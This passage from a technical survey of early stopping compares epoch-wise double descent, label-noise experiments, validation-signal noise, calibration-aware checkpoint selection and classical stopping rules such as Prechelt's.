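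When there are more features than examples, the formula's numerator (the training loss) and its denominator both go to zero. Under gradient descent the unfitted part of each direction is $e^{-st}$, so late in training almost all of what remains unfitted is in the slowest direction. The numerator averages the squares of these remainders and the denominator squares their average, so if one remainder out of $n$ dominates, the ratio is about $n$ times too large. Under ridge, as the penalty falls, the remainders all shrink at the same rate and the ratio levels off.

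The additive penalty of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem in one sense, since it remains correct on average for fresh labels at the *training* inputs. But with 6,000 features and 3,000 examples, that is the wrong thing to estimate, because at least 3,000 directions in feature space are orthogonal to every training input. The model learns nothing about these directions, and its predictions at the training inputs don't reveal this. A new input will have components in all of them. Degrees of freedom measure only how far the model has fitted the directions present in the training inputs. That covers most of what matters for error on new inputs when examples are plentiful, and perhaps half of it here.

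Patil and colleagues prove the opposite for leave-one-out cross-validation. Its estimate converges to the true error at all stopping times at once, so the model it selects is, in the limit, as good as the best one on the path. The proof requires light-tailed features and noise, but the true function need not be linear. Ordinary validation has no such guarantee in this setting. Patil and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single split, or cross-validation with five or ten parts, can be badly biased when the numbers of features and examples are similar, because holding out that many examples noticeably changes the trained model.

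The remaining obstacle is computation. When features and examples are about equal in number, leave-one-out without a shortcut takes on the order of $n^3 k$ operations for $k$ steps. The corrected shortcut is exact and takes on the order of $n^3 + n^2 k + n k^2$, about a thousand times fewer for 3,000 examples and 3,000 steps. Patil and colleagues regard it as showing that exact shortcuts are possible, since it requires a decomposition of the data matrix that is itself too slow for large problems. It also works only because a linear model's predictions are linear in the labels. For a deep network trained on 50,000 images, exact leave-one-out still means training the network 50,000 times.

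## Theory: when test error falls twice or never rises

The stopping rules for linear models are designed to find the bottom of a curve that falls once and then rises. Test error in deep networks does not always behave this way. Sometimes it falls, rises and falls again as the same network keeps training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. A rule that stops at the first rise can then miss a better checkpoint later in training. In other runs, test error keeps falling until the network has fitted every wrong label in its training data, and barely rises after that, so stopping early gains almost nothing. One explanation for double descent uses a capacity measure.

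### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

$$\text{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and admit that they have no principled way to choose it. The "procedure" includes the network, the optimizer and the number of epochs, so the complexity of a fixed network grows as it trains. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 images after 100 epochs and 60,000 after 1,000. If its training set has 50,000 images, its complexity passes the size of the training set between those two epochs. At that point the network starts to interpolate, meaning that it fits every training example, including those with wrong labels.

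Nakkiran and colleagues argue that Rademacher complexity cannot locate the peak in test error, because it depends on neither the true labels nor the length of training. Their measure depends on both, but computing it requires training from scratch on datasets of many sizes. With a single dataset, one can observe only when training error gets close to zero.

Their hypothesis has three parts:

- If the complexity is well below the number of examples, raising it lowers test error.
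- If the complexity is well above the number of examples, raising it also lowers test error.
- If the two are about equal, raising it may lower or increase test error.

To test this over the course of training, they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones and trained networks of several widths for up to 4,000 epochs. Test error fell steadily in networks too small to fit the data. In medium-sized networks, just large enough to fit it, test error fell and then rose in the textbook U shape. In large networks it fell, rose to a peak around the point where training error approached zero, and fell again. The pattern held across three optimizers and three step-size schedules. They saw no epoch-wise double descent in settings without added wrong labels.

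Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that early stopping helps only in a "relatively narrow" regime, where models are just able to fit their data. This doesn't quite follow from their hypothesis, which implies that test error falls again once complexity is large enough, but not that it falls below the first minimum. It did in some of their runs with 10% label noise, but later experiments on whether it usually does had more complicated results.

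### Two U-curves on different clocks

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) argue in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* that test error can fall twice because a network learns different things at different speeds. They argue that each has its own U-shaped error curve, and that the sum of two such curves with minima at different times can have two dips. They reject the idea that growing complexity causes the second descent.

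Linear regression is enough to show this. As in gradient flow, each feature's error is unlearned signal plus fitted noise. After $t$ steps of size $\eta_i$, a feature with variance $s_i$ and true weight $b_i$ contributes

$$U_i(t) = s_i b_i^2 (1 - \eta_i s_i)^{2t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - (1-\eta_i s_i)^t\right)^2 .$$

Heckel and Yilmaz use two features. The fast one has variance 1 and weight 1.5, and the slow one has variance 0.0225 and weight 10. Both have a signal of 2.25, but with a step size of 0.05 for both, the slow one takes about 44 times as long to learn. If we set the noise term $\sigma^2/n$ to 2, which is a lot of noise, the errors are:

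| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total error | Degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 0.58 |
| 76 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 | 1.06 |
| 351 | 2.00 | 1.23 | 3.23 | 1.33 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| ∞ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Test error first reaches a low point when the model's fit to the fast feature generalizes best and the model has hardly begun to learn the slow one. Error then rises as the model fits noise in the fast feature, and falls again as it learns the slow feature's signal. This pattern does not require more weights than examples, and the formula is most accurate when there are far more examples than features.

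The second dip is also a poor compromise, because by step 670 the fast feature has been overfitted for hundreds of steps. Giving each feature its own step size, chosen so that all the U-curves reach their minimum at the same step, fixes this. In this example, multiplying the slow feature's step size by 44 brings both features to their minimum at step 15, where the total error is 2.12 instead of 3.06, and the second descent disappears. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that aligning the minima this way gives the lowest error any choice of step sizes can reach. The best step sizes depend on the signal and noise in each feature, which are normally unknown, so they suggest tuning the step sizes by trial, which in practice would require held-out data.

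For neural networks, they bound the test error of a very wide two-layer network. The bound is again a sum of U-curves, whose timing depends on the initialization and step sizes of the two layers. For deeper networks they have only experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise, the last layer of a five-layer convolutional network learned faster than the others. Lowering that layer's step size removed the second descent and improved the best test error reached during training. Slowing the later half of ResNet-18's layers also removed its second descent. They also measured the variance of the five-layer network's predictions, which is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. It kept rising with training, whereas in the usual explanation of double descent across model sizes, variance rises and then falls.

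Other work supports the idea of different learning speeds. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, derive the test error of a linear model with fast and slow features and find a second descent that begins as the slow features start to fit. They also trained a wide ResNet-18 with different weight penalties on data with 15% label noise. A strong penalty prevented overfitting, a medium one gave a single U-shaped test error curve (the model never learned the slow features), and a weak one gave double descent. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds the difference in speed between the network's internal features and the final layer, which turns them into an answer. During double descent, a new linear classifier trained on the internal features was more accurate than the network, so the final layer was using them poorly.

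### Only a middling amount of noise defeats simple stopping

It would help to know when the first dip in test error is better than the end of training. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) built a linear model in which noise affects only the fast directions. They reason that error can rise in the middle of training only if the fast directions are noisy, and can fall later only if the slow ones are fairly clean.

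The two-feature example shows what follows. Let the fast feature have signal $A$ and noise $v$, let the slow one have signal $B$ and no noise, and let the slow one learn at a fraction $r$ of the fast one's speed. The first dip has an error of about $Av/(A+v) + B$, and the end of training has an error of $v$. So a rise occurs, and training through it pays off, when roughly

$$4rB \;<\; \frac{v^2}{A+v} \;<\; B .$$

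Below the lower limit, the model learns the slow feature fast enough to offset the error added by fitting noise, so test error never rises. Above the upper limit, fitting noise adds more error than learning the slow feature removes, so test error is lowest at the first dip. With the signals and speeds used above, the limits correspond to noise terms of about 0.8 and 3.6.

Stephenson and Lee's full model has many directions, and they vary the noise and the ratio of features to examples. The test error follows one of four kinds of curve, depending on whether it descends a second time and whether it is lowest before the end of training. Double descent occurs only when the numbers of features and examples are similar and the noise exceeds a threshold. When the noise exceeds a second threshold, the first minimum is lower than the second, so stopping there is best.

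They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several widths with up to 10% of labels wrong, using ten random seeds for each setting. Without label noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. At the standard width, double descent appeared at 2.5% noise, and test error was lowest at the end of training for noise between 2.5% and 5%. In a wider network, that range was 2.5% to 7.5%. At 10% noise, both networks had lower test error at the first dip. Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite in their 10% runs, so the noise level alone doesn't determine which dip is lower. The optimizer and the step sizes probably matter too.

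Stephenson and Lee ran two further experiments that bear on the cause. In one, they removed fine detail from the training images, keeping only the 100 patterns of pixels that account for 90% of the variation. The second descent vanished and the network became less accurate, as one would expect if the descent came from useful features that are learned slowly. In the other experiment, they trained the network normally and then, at each epoch, replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation to the values they would reach after unlimited training. This removed double descent at every noise level from 0% to 40%, and the error was as low as or lower than with standard training.

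Stephenson and Lee call this last result a counterexample to the effective-complexity hypothesis, because their modified procedure can fit more examples than the training set contains but test error has no peak. They add that the hypothesis would predict double descent at every noise level, and they saw none below 2.5%. Both objections have some force, but the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall when complexity is close to the number of examples, so the absence of a peak does not strictly contradict it. The more serious problem is that the hypothesis predicts very little in the range where someone has to decide when to stop.

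Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. All three eventually fit the clean and the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest had a second descent in test error, although the smaller two trained for a million epochs. So fitting the whole training set is not enough to cause a second descent.

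### Does early stopping make double descent irrelevant?

*Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), an AI Alignment Forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that double descent matters because it shows that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. A commenter called samsamoa objected that the effect appears only if one trains far longer than necessary. Samsamoa argued that with early stopping on a validation set, more data and bigger models always help, and that since everyone uses early stopping in realistic settings, the odd behavior at zero training loss is just confusing. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the irregularity, but was interested in why bigger models do better, which Hubinger attributed partly to training having better built-in preferences among the solutions a bigger model offers. Samsamoa answered that both effects probably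 improve performance smoothly at every size, with no sharp switch between regimes. Rohin Shah, also in the thread, doubted that double descent occurs in most realistic settings at all.

For comparisons between models of different sizes, samsamoa was mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues say that many of the effects they report disappear with ideal early stopping, though they found an exception in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) with no added noise. But the argument doesn't apply to training time. If we stop at the first dip in test error, we can't tell whether the second would be lower, and in Stephenson and Lee's middle range of noise it was.

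### Random labels on automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, ask whether stopping early helps even when a large share of the labels is pure noise. Their training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by a coin flip. Nothing about an automobile predicts its label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorizing them. During training, they tracked the test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs and the share of automobiles that the network still got wrong.

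They trained convolutional and residual networks of different depths, with about 1, 10 and 100 weights per training image, for 1,500 epochs, and averaged about 30 runs for each. In a network with frozen random features, and in the smaller or shallower trained networks, test error rose as the network memorized the last automobiles. That matches the small MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes, whose accuracy collapsed as it learned its wrong labels. In the larger, deeper networks, test error was lowest after the network had memorized every automobile, and it hardly rose afterwards.

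Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked this by switching to cross-entropy with randomly cropped and flipped images, changing the batch size and the amount of data, and raising the share of random labels as high as 80%. The level of test error changed a lot, but the late rise stayed small. They also put the random labels on cats and dogs instead of automobiles, in case the network was treating automobiles as a separate category that the test didn't cover. The result mostly held, though some architectures trained with squared loss kept a visible gap between their best and final error.

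This is hard to reconcile with Stephenson and Lee's finding that a wide ResNet-18 does better at the first dip with 10% wrong labels. Labeling 20% of the cats and dogs by coin flip leaves about 10% of labels wrong, so the noise is comparable. Network size doesn't explain the difference either, since ResNet-18 has some 11 million weights for 50,000 images. The experiments also differ in the number of classes (two against ten), the size of the dataset and the training recipe, among other things, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. The claim that large, deep image classifiers don't need early stopping is therefore still a hypothesis, as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová present it.

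### One number decides whether to stop

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solve a kernel model exactly to show that such behavior is possible. The inputs are random points in $d$ dimensions. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels indicate which side of a plane the point lies on, and the rest are coin flips. The number of examples and the dimension grow without limit at a fixed ratio.

In high dimensions two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, and this simplifies the kernel. Between different examples, only its linear part matters. The curved part matters only when the model compares an example with itself. The kernel therefore behaves like the sum of two pieces:

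$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I .$$

Here $C$ is the table of inner products between the training inputs, divided by $d$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first piece lets the model learn the shared rule. The second lets it adjust to each training example separately, fitting that example's label with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. The important quantity is the ratio $b = \mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2 = \cot^2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is called the "kernel angle".

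At rescaled time $\tau$, the model has learned the following fraction of a direction with eigenvalue $s$, as far as new inputs are concerned:

$$F_\tau(s) = \frac{s}{s+b}\left(1 - e^{-\tau(s+b)}\right).$$

At the end of training this becomes $s/(s+b)$, the fraction that ridge regression fits with a penalty of $b$. The private adjustments have absorbed the noise, so the model reproduces every training label exactly, but on new inputs it still behaves as if it had been trained with that ridge penalty.

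The best possible penalty is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels, which here is

$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1 .$$

This is 0.94 when 10% of labels are random, 1.45 at 20% and 5.28 at 50%. For squared error on new inputs, the role of $b_c$ is easy to see. The fraction learned in each direction rises towards $s/(s+b)$, and the best fraction is $s/(s+b_c)$. If $b$ is at least $b_c$, the model never overshoots and training longer always helps. If $b$ is smaller, every direction eventually overshoots. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that the same boundary holds for classification error, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions and however large the initial weights. There are three regimes:

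- When $b < b_c$, the kernel puts most of its strength into the shared rule. Test error falls and then rises, so the best stopping time is finite.
- When $b > b_c$, the kernel puts too much into memorizing. Test error falls until interpolation, but it ends higher than it would with a better kernel.
- When $b = b_c$, test error also falls until interpolation, and it ends lower than any of these kernels achieves at any other time.

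The boundary is sharp, but crossing it changes little. For a kernel with $b \approx 1.89$, stopping early starts to help once more than 26% of labels are random, and the benefits marked on the paper's map range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. When $b$ is too small, an explicit ridge penalty of the right size does strictly better than stopping at the best time. A model can be poor even if its test error never rises late in training, since the late rise is absent throughout the second regime.

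None of this explains how the deep networks behave, because the kernel is fixed, whereas a network learns its own features during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not show that large networks end up near $b_c$ or have any equivalent of $b$. They also cite two theoretical analyses of shallow networks that do learn features, and in both, fitting noisy labels eventually hurts. So no theory yet explains why depth and size should remove the late rise, or predicts whether the test error of a particular network on a particular dataset will have one dip, two dips or no rise.

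### What these curves do to stopping rules

When the second dip is the better one, a validation rule with short patience will almost certainly miss it. In the two-feature example, the first dip comes at step 16 and error doesn't fall below that level again until step 352, so the rule would need a patience of more than 335 steps. The seven-layer network of Kubo and colleagues learned only clean labels until around epoch 100 and began its second descent after about 7,000 epochs, longer than most people would wait. Post-hoc selection would work, but it requires the full run.

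Capacity doesn't solve this problem. In the example, the degrees of freedom grow smoothly through both dips and the peak between them. A plateau rule that stops once the degrees of freedom have grown by less than 1% of their final value over ten steps would end the run at step 83, where the error is 3.83, practically the worst point after the first dip. Stopping when effective complexity reaches the number of examples is just as bad, because that is roughly where Nakkiran and colleagues find the peak. The 1993 criterion of Wang and colleagues does better because, on average, it follows the true error curve up to a constant. It therefore has both dips, and its lowest value over the whole run is in the right place. But stopping at its first minimum fails in the same way as short patience.

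When noise is heavy, the first dip in test error is the best stopping point, and short patience works well as long as random fluctuations in validation loss don't trigger it early. A balance rule that stops at its first minimum is also about right if it accounts for noise correctly.

Where test error improves until interpolation, stopping with short patience loses any remaining improvement. The choice of stopping signal may be the more serious problem. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured test *error*, and in their cross-entropy runs the networks grew more confident after they had memorized every label. That can raise validation *loss* while the error stays flat, and a rule based on the loss would then stop training unnecessarily.

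A capacity penalty has a different fault in this regime. The 1993 criterion estimates error at the *training* inputs, so it counts memorized noise in full. In the kernel model, that noise barely affects predictions at new inputs when $b$ is large, yet the criterion always picks a finite stopping time, even when the best choice is to train to the end. To avoid this mistake, a capacity rule would have to measure how much of the growing capacity is harmless because it mainly affects predictions at the training inputs. The degrees of freedom don't separate this capacity from the rest.

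## Experiments on the validation signal

A capacity rule is worth using only if it picks better stopping points than validation loss does. How hard that is depends on how often, and why, validation loss picks a bad stopping point. The first large comparison of stopping rules, from the 1990s, suggested that a validation rule loses little by stopping early.

### Fourteen rules, 1,296 runs

Prechelt compared fourteen rules that all return the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss so far. They differ only in when they end the run, and they come in three families, each of which looks at a different feature of the validation curve:

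- GL ("generalization loss") rules stop when validation loss is more than a set percentage above its lowest value so far. GL2 allows 2%.
- UP rules ignore the size of the increase. The validation loss is checked every five epochs, and UP4 stops after four increases in a row.
- PQ rules divide the GL percentage by a measure of recent progress on the training data, and stop when the quotient passes a threshold. While training loss is still falling fast, they tolerate a larger rise in validation loss, on the theory that further training may repair it.

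The test bed was Proben1, a collection of twelve real prediction problems with between 214 and 7,200 examples each. Prechelt split each problem in three ways and trained networks of twelve shapes three times on each split. All fourteen rules were applied to every run, so differences between them do not come from lucky starting weights. Here are six of the rules, with training time and test error relative to GL2:

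| Rule | Training time | Test error | Runs in which it found the lowest validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| UP6 | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The slowest rule takes four times as much training as the fastest and lowers the test error by about 4%, for example from 0.100 to 0.096. On average, it ran for about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint it returned. No family of rules was clearly better than the others. The journal version of the study, *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998), recommends UP rules for the best average result from a single run, and GL rules for training several networks and keeping the best one.

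Waiting longer to stop gained so little because the later minima in these validation curves were never much lower than the early ones. With epoch-wise double descent, a later minimum can be much lower, but Prechelt's networks had at most 32 hidden units and trained for at most 3,000 epochs, so double descent probably had little chance to appear.

The last column compares each rule only with the other thirteen, and only on validation data. The study therefore measures the loss from stopping too soon, but not the full selection gap, which also includes the loss when the validation set favors the wrong checkpoint. Results on the "building" problem suggest how large this second loss can be. One of its three splits was in chronological order, so the validation examples came from a different period than the training examples. The GL rules did very badly on this problem, while the slower UP and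 PQ rules did well.

### How much noise 1,000 images leave

For 1,000 images at 90% accuracy, the standard error is about one percentage point, from the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true accuracy and $n$ is the number of images.

Two checkpoints of one run are evaluated on the same validation images, which cancels part of the sampling error when they are compared. If each checkpoint misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and 80 of these are the same, the checkpoints differ on 40 images. The standard error of the difference in their error rates is then $\sqrt{40}/1000$, or 0.63 percentage points. With a separate validation set of the same size for each checkpoint, it would be 1.34 points.

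That is still a lot, because checkpoints late in a run may differ by only a few tenths of a point. Imagine 100 checkpoints whose true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the same amount of validation noise as above. On average, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy will look 1.35 points better than the typical checkpoint but will really be only 0.42 points better. The best of the 100 is 0.75 points better, so the selection gap is 0.33 points. It would be 0.07 points with 10,000 validation images and 0.51 with 250. (Neighboring checkpoints in a real run resemble each other, so there are fewer than 100 truly different ones to choose from, and the real gap would be smaller.)

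Noisy validation measurements do more damage when they also determine when to stop. Suppose that true accuracy rises by 0.01 points per epoch and that each epoch's measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, as the example above implies. A measurement two standard deviations too high sets a record 0.9 points above the trend, and true accuracy takes 90 epochs to reach it. A later measurement may beat the record sooner, but there is about a 44% chance that none of the next 20 does, in which case a rule with a patience of 20 would stop a run that was still improving.

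### Why loss rises while accuracy holds

Validation loss and validation accuracy often disagree about the best epoch, even on a very large validation set, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 on 1% of the examples, each of those examples has a loss of 6.9, and together they add about 0.07 to the average. Accuracy need not change, because the network may have misclassified the same examples earlier with less confidence. An extra 0.07 is a large increase for a good CIFAR-10 classifier, whose total loss may be around 0.15.

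Such examples also make the loss noisier. A validation set of 1,000 images would contain about ten of them, give or take three, and that variation alone moves the average loss by about 0.02.

*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a small experiment in which validation loss followed the usual pattern, reaching its lowest point around epochs 4 to 6 and then rising to 1.13. Between epochs 6 and 9, training loss fell by more than 60%, while validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6%. According to Apicella and colleagues, Venter, Theunissen and Davel traced rising validation loss with stable or even improving accuracy to a small group of examples with extremely large losses. Language models can also keep improving on downstream tasks while their validation loss rises, according to *Diffusion Language Models are Super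 Data Learners* (2025).

The CIFAR-10 paper concludes that training should stop near the minimum of the validation loss, because later checkpoints are overconfident and no more accurate. That is reasonable if the checkpoint is used as is. But overconfidence can be corrected after training, and if it is, the minimum of the validation loss is the wrong place to stop.

### Refinement and calibration

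*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's loss into calibration error and refinement error. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability. Calibration error is the loss that comes from miscalibration. Refinement error is the rest, and it measures how well the outputs separate the classes, whatever probabilities are attached to them.

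Their formal definition allows any function $g$ to convert the network's outputs into new probabilities. If $f$ is the network, then

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g\, \text{loss}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \text{loss}(f) - \min_g\, \text{loss}(g \circ f).$$

So calibration error is the loss that the best possible conversion would remove, and refinement error is what would remain. Two invented checkpoints of a yes-or-no classifier show why this matters for stopping. Each is always equally sure of its answer:

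| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Loss after recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 88% | 0.88 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Later | 90% | 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.325 |

The earlier checkpoint has a much lower validation loss. But the later one is more accurate, and lowering its confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 makes its loss the lower of the two.

In practice, minimizing over every possible $g$ would overfit the validation set, so Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number. It multiplies the logarithms of the predicted probabilities by a constant $\beta$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A $\beta$ below one makes the network less sure of itself, and no value of $\beta$ changes which class comes first. Their rule has four steps:

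1. After each epoch, find the $\beta$ that gives the lowest validation loss.
2. Record that lowest loss.
3. At the end of training, keep the checkpoint with the smallest recorded value.
4. Apply that checkpoint's $\beta$ to its predictions.

Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minima at different epochs. In image classification, the network eventually classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then lower the training loss mainly by becoming more confident. It makes more mistakes on new images, so there it becomes overconfident and calibration error rises. Refinement error may still be falling, because the network is still learning to tell the classes apart. Stopping at the minimum validation loss is therefore a compromise that minimizes neither error.

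Berta and colleagues prove that calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different points in a much simpler case, a linear classifier trained on two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The vector's length sets the classifier's confidence, and there is always one length at which calibration error is zero. They vary the strength of a weight penalty instead of the training time. As the penalty weakens, calibration error reaches its minimum first if most features are about equally informative, while refinement error tends to reach its minimum first if a few good features are mixed with many poor ones. Selecting on refinement error lowers the final loss by 2% in one typical example and by up to 25% where the minima are far apart.

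This also matters for capacity rules, since the length of the weight vector is a common capacity measure. In this model, a weight vector that is too long raises the loss without changing any predicted class, and fitting one number after training corrects this. A rule that stops training because the weights have grown may be preventing an increase in loss that is easy to undo.

### What the refinement rule gains

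The gains on real data are consistent but modest. Berta and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet for 300 epochs on three datasets, ten times each, with 10% of the training images held out. They applied temperature scaling to every selected checkpoint, so the comparison below concerns only the choice of epoch:

| Network and dataset | Test loss, chosen by validation loss | Test loss, chosen by refinement | Accuracy, validation loss | Accuracy, refinement |
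| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |

On the third dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the two rules were nearly tied. Choosing the epoch by validation accuracy matched the refinement rule's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but gave a higher loss on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

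They also ran tests on 196 tabular datasets with two neural networks and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees. The advantage of the refinement rule became clear only at about 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to favor either rule. On average, choosing by validation loss gave the earliest epochs, while choosing by loss after temperature scaling or by accuracy gave later ones. On the tabular data, choosing by accuracy often gave a poor loss even after recalibration.

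All these tabular runs continued to the last epoch, and the rule picked a checkpoint afterwards. So the experiments show that refinement ranks checkpoints well, but they don't show that it is a good signal for when to end a run.

### Measuring the model that will be used

Berta and colleagues built on an observation in *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) that temperature scaling brings the loss and error curves back into agreement. Practitioners often recalibrate a network after training, average its weights over many epochs, or combine the predictions of several networks. More generally, Ranjan and colleagues argue that validation performance should be measured after any such processing, because the best epoch can change completely.

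The most extreme example uses CIFAR-10 images with human-made labels, about 40% of which are wrong. A single ResNet-18 had its lowest test error around epoch 5, while a combination of eight such networks, each with its weights averaged over all epochs so far, had its lowest around epoch 60. On a dataset of satellite photographs, choosing the epoch after this kind of processing lowered test error by more than three percentage points, compared with choosing it first and processing the network later.

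Weight averaging also reduces noise in the validation curve. A single network's curve fluctuates widely from epoch to epoch, while the averaged network's curve is smooth and therefore a more reliable basis for stopping. Averaging and combining networks also flattened the peak of epoch-wise double descent, so a rule with short patience would be less likely to stop at the first dip. Temperature scaling did not always help, since it sometimes produced a double descent that the raw loss did not have.

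### Ranking checkpoints is easier than ending a run

Apicella and colleagues test the difference between these two uses of the validation signal most directly. They used the 26 tabular datasets and also trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained networks with three losses: cross-entropy, PolyLoss (here cross-entropy plus the probability given to wrong classes) and C-Loss, which levels off for badly wrong predictions and so limits how much one confident mistake can add. They also used each loss as a validation signal, along with the target score itself, which was accuracy, macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient (a score that accounts for every kind of confusion between classes).

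The table shows the selection gap in accuracy for networks trained with cross-entropy. In 95% of cases, the gap was no larger than the figure given:

| Data and protocol | Cross-entropy | PolyLoss | C-Loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabular, chosen after the full run | 12.5% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 10.4% |
| Tabular, patience of 20 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Images, chosen after the full run | 18.3% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
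| Images, patience of 20 | 18.3% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

On images, validation cross-entropy did about ten times worse than accuracy or C-Loss. Its gap was the same with and without patience, so ending the run early can't be the main cause. The likely cause is the mismatch described above, in which the loss reached its minimum while accuracy was still far below its peak. C-Loss avoids this because it limits the effect of confident mistakes.

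On tabular data, accuracy was the best signal for ranking finished checkpoints and the worst for deciding when to stop a run. Macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient behaved similarly, and the safest signal for a patience rule was the loss the network was trained on. Apicella and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but accuracy's coarseness may be part of the reason. Their smallest datasets have about 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so accuracy can change only in steps of 0.74 percentage points. A small improvement in the network changes the loss but often leaves accuracy the same, and their patience rule counts a tie as a failure to improve. The patience was also very short for these runs, which lasted 20,000 epochs.

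Training with C-Loss produced the worst failures. With macro-F1 as both the target and the stopping signal, the gap on images reached 97%, meaning that some runs ended before the network had learned much. Using the same signal only to rank the checkpoints of complete runs gave a gap of 3.7%.

No signal performed best in every case, and Apicella and colleagues found no simple property of the task that predicts the gap. They varied the number of weights per training example from 0.3 to 50 and found no consistent effect. So network size, the crudest capacity measure, does not predict when validation is trustworthy.

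Luck probably inflates these gaps, because the best test score is the highest of 20,000. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, each test fold has 100, so one example changes the score by one percentage point. Apicella and colleagues also used a single patience value and did not vary the size of the validation set separately, so their results can't show how much of each gap comes from sampling noise.

### Teaching a classifier to read the curve

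In *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check*, Li, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognize overfitting from the validation curve, instead of writing rules for its shape by hand as Prechelt did. They generated 432 training histories on the same twelve Proben1 problems, labeled them by hand and discarded the doubtful ones, which left 44 that overfit and 375 that did not. The most successful version stretches or compresses the curves in time to align a new curve with these examples, then gives it the label of the closest matches.

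To decide when to stop, the classifier looks at a window of recent epochs, every ten epochs, and ends the run when it detects overfitting. The user then keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss so far. Li and colleagues tested this on 40 histories from published research and compared it with a patience rule whose patience equaled the length of the window. The delay is the number of epochs between the best epoch and the end of the run:

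| Window or patience | Median delay, patience rule | Median delay, classifier | Classifier found the best epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 epochs | 20 | 31 | 78% |
| 40 epochs | 40 | 27 | 83% |
| 60 epochs | 60 | 37.5 | 90% |
| 80 epochs | 80 | 42.5 | 98% |

With a patience of 20, the ordinary rule found the best epoch less than half the time. With a patience of 40 to 45, it succeeded in about 85% of cases, but the classifier with a 60-epoch window was slightly faster and slightly more reliable. Smoothing the validation curve with a ten-epoch moving average before applying patience did not help, and at a patience of 40 it raised the median delay to 43.5 epochs.

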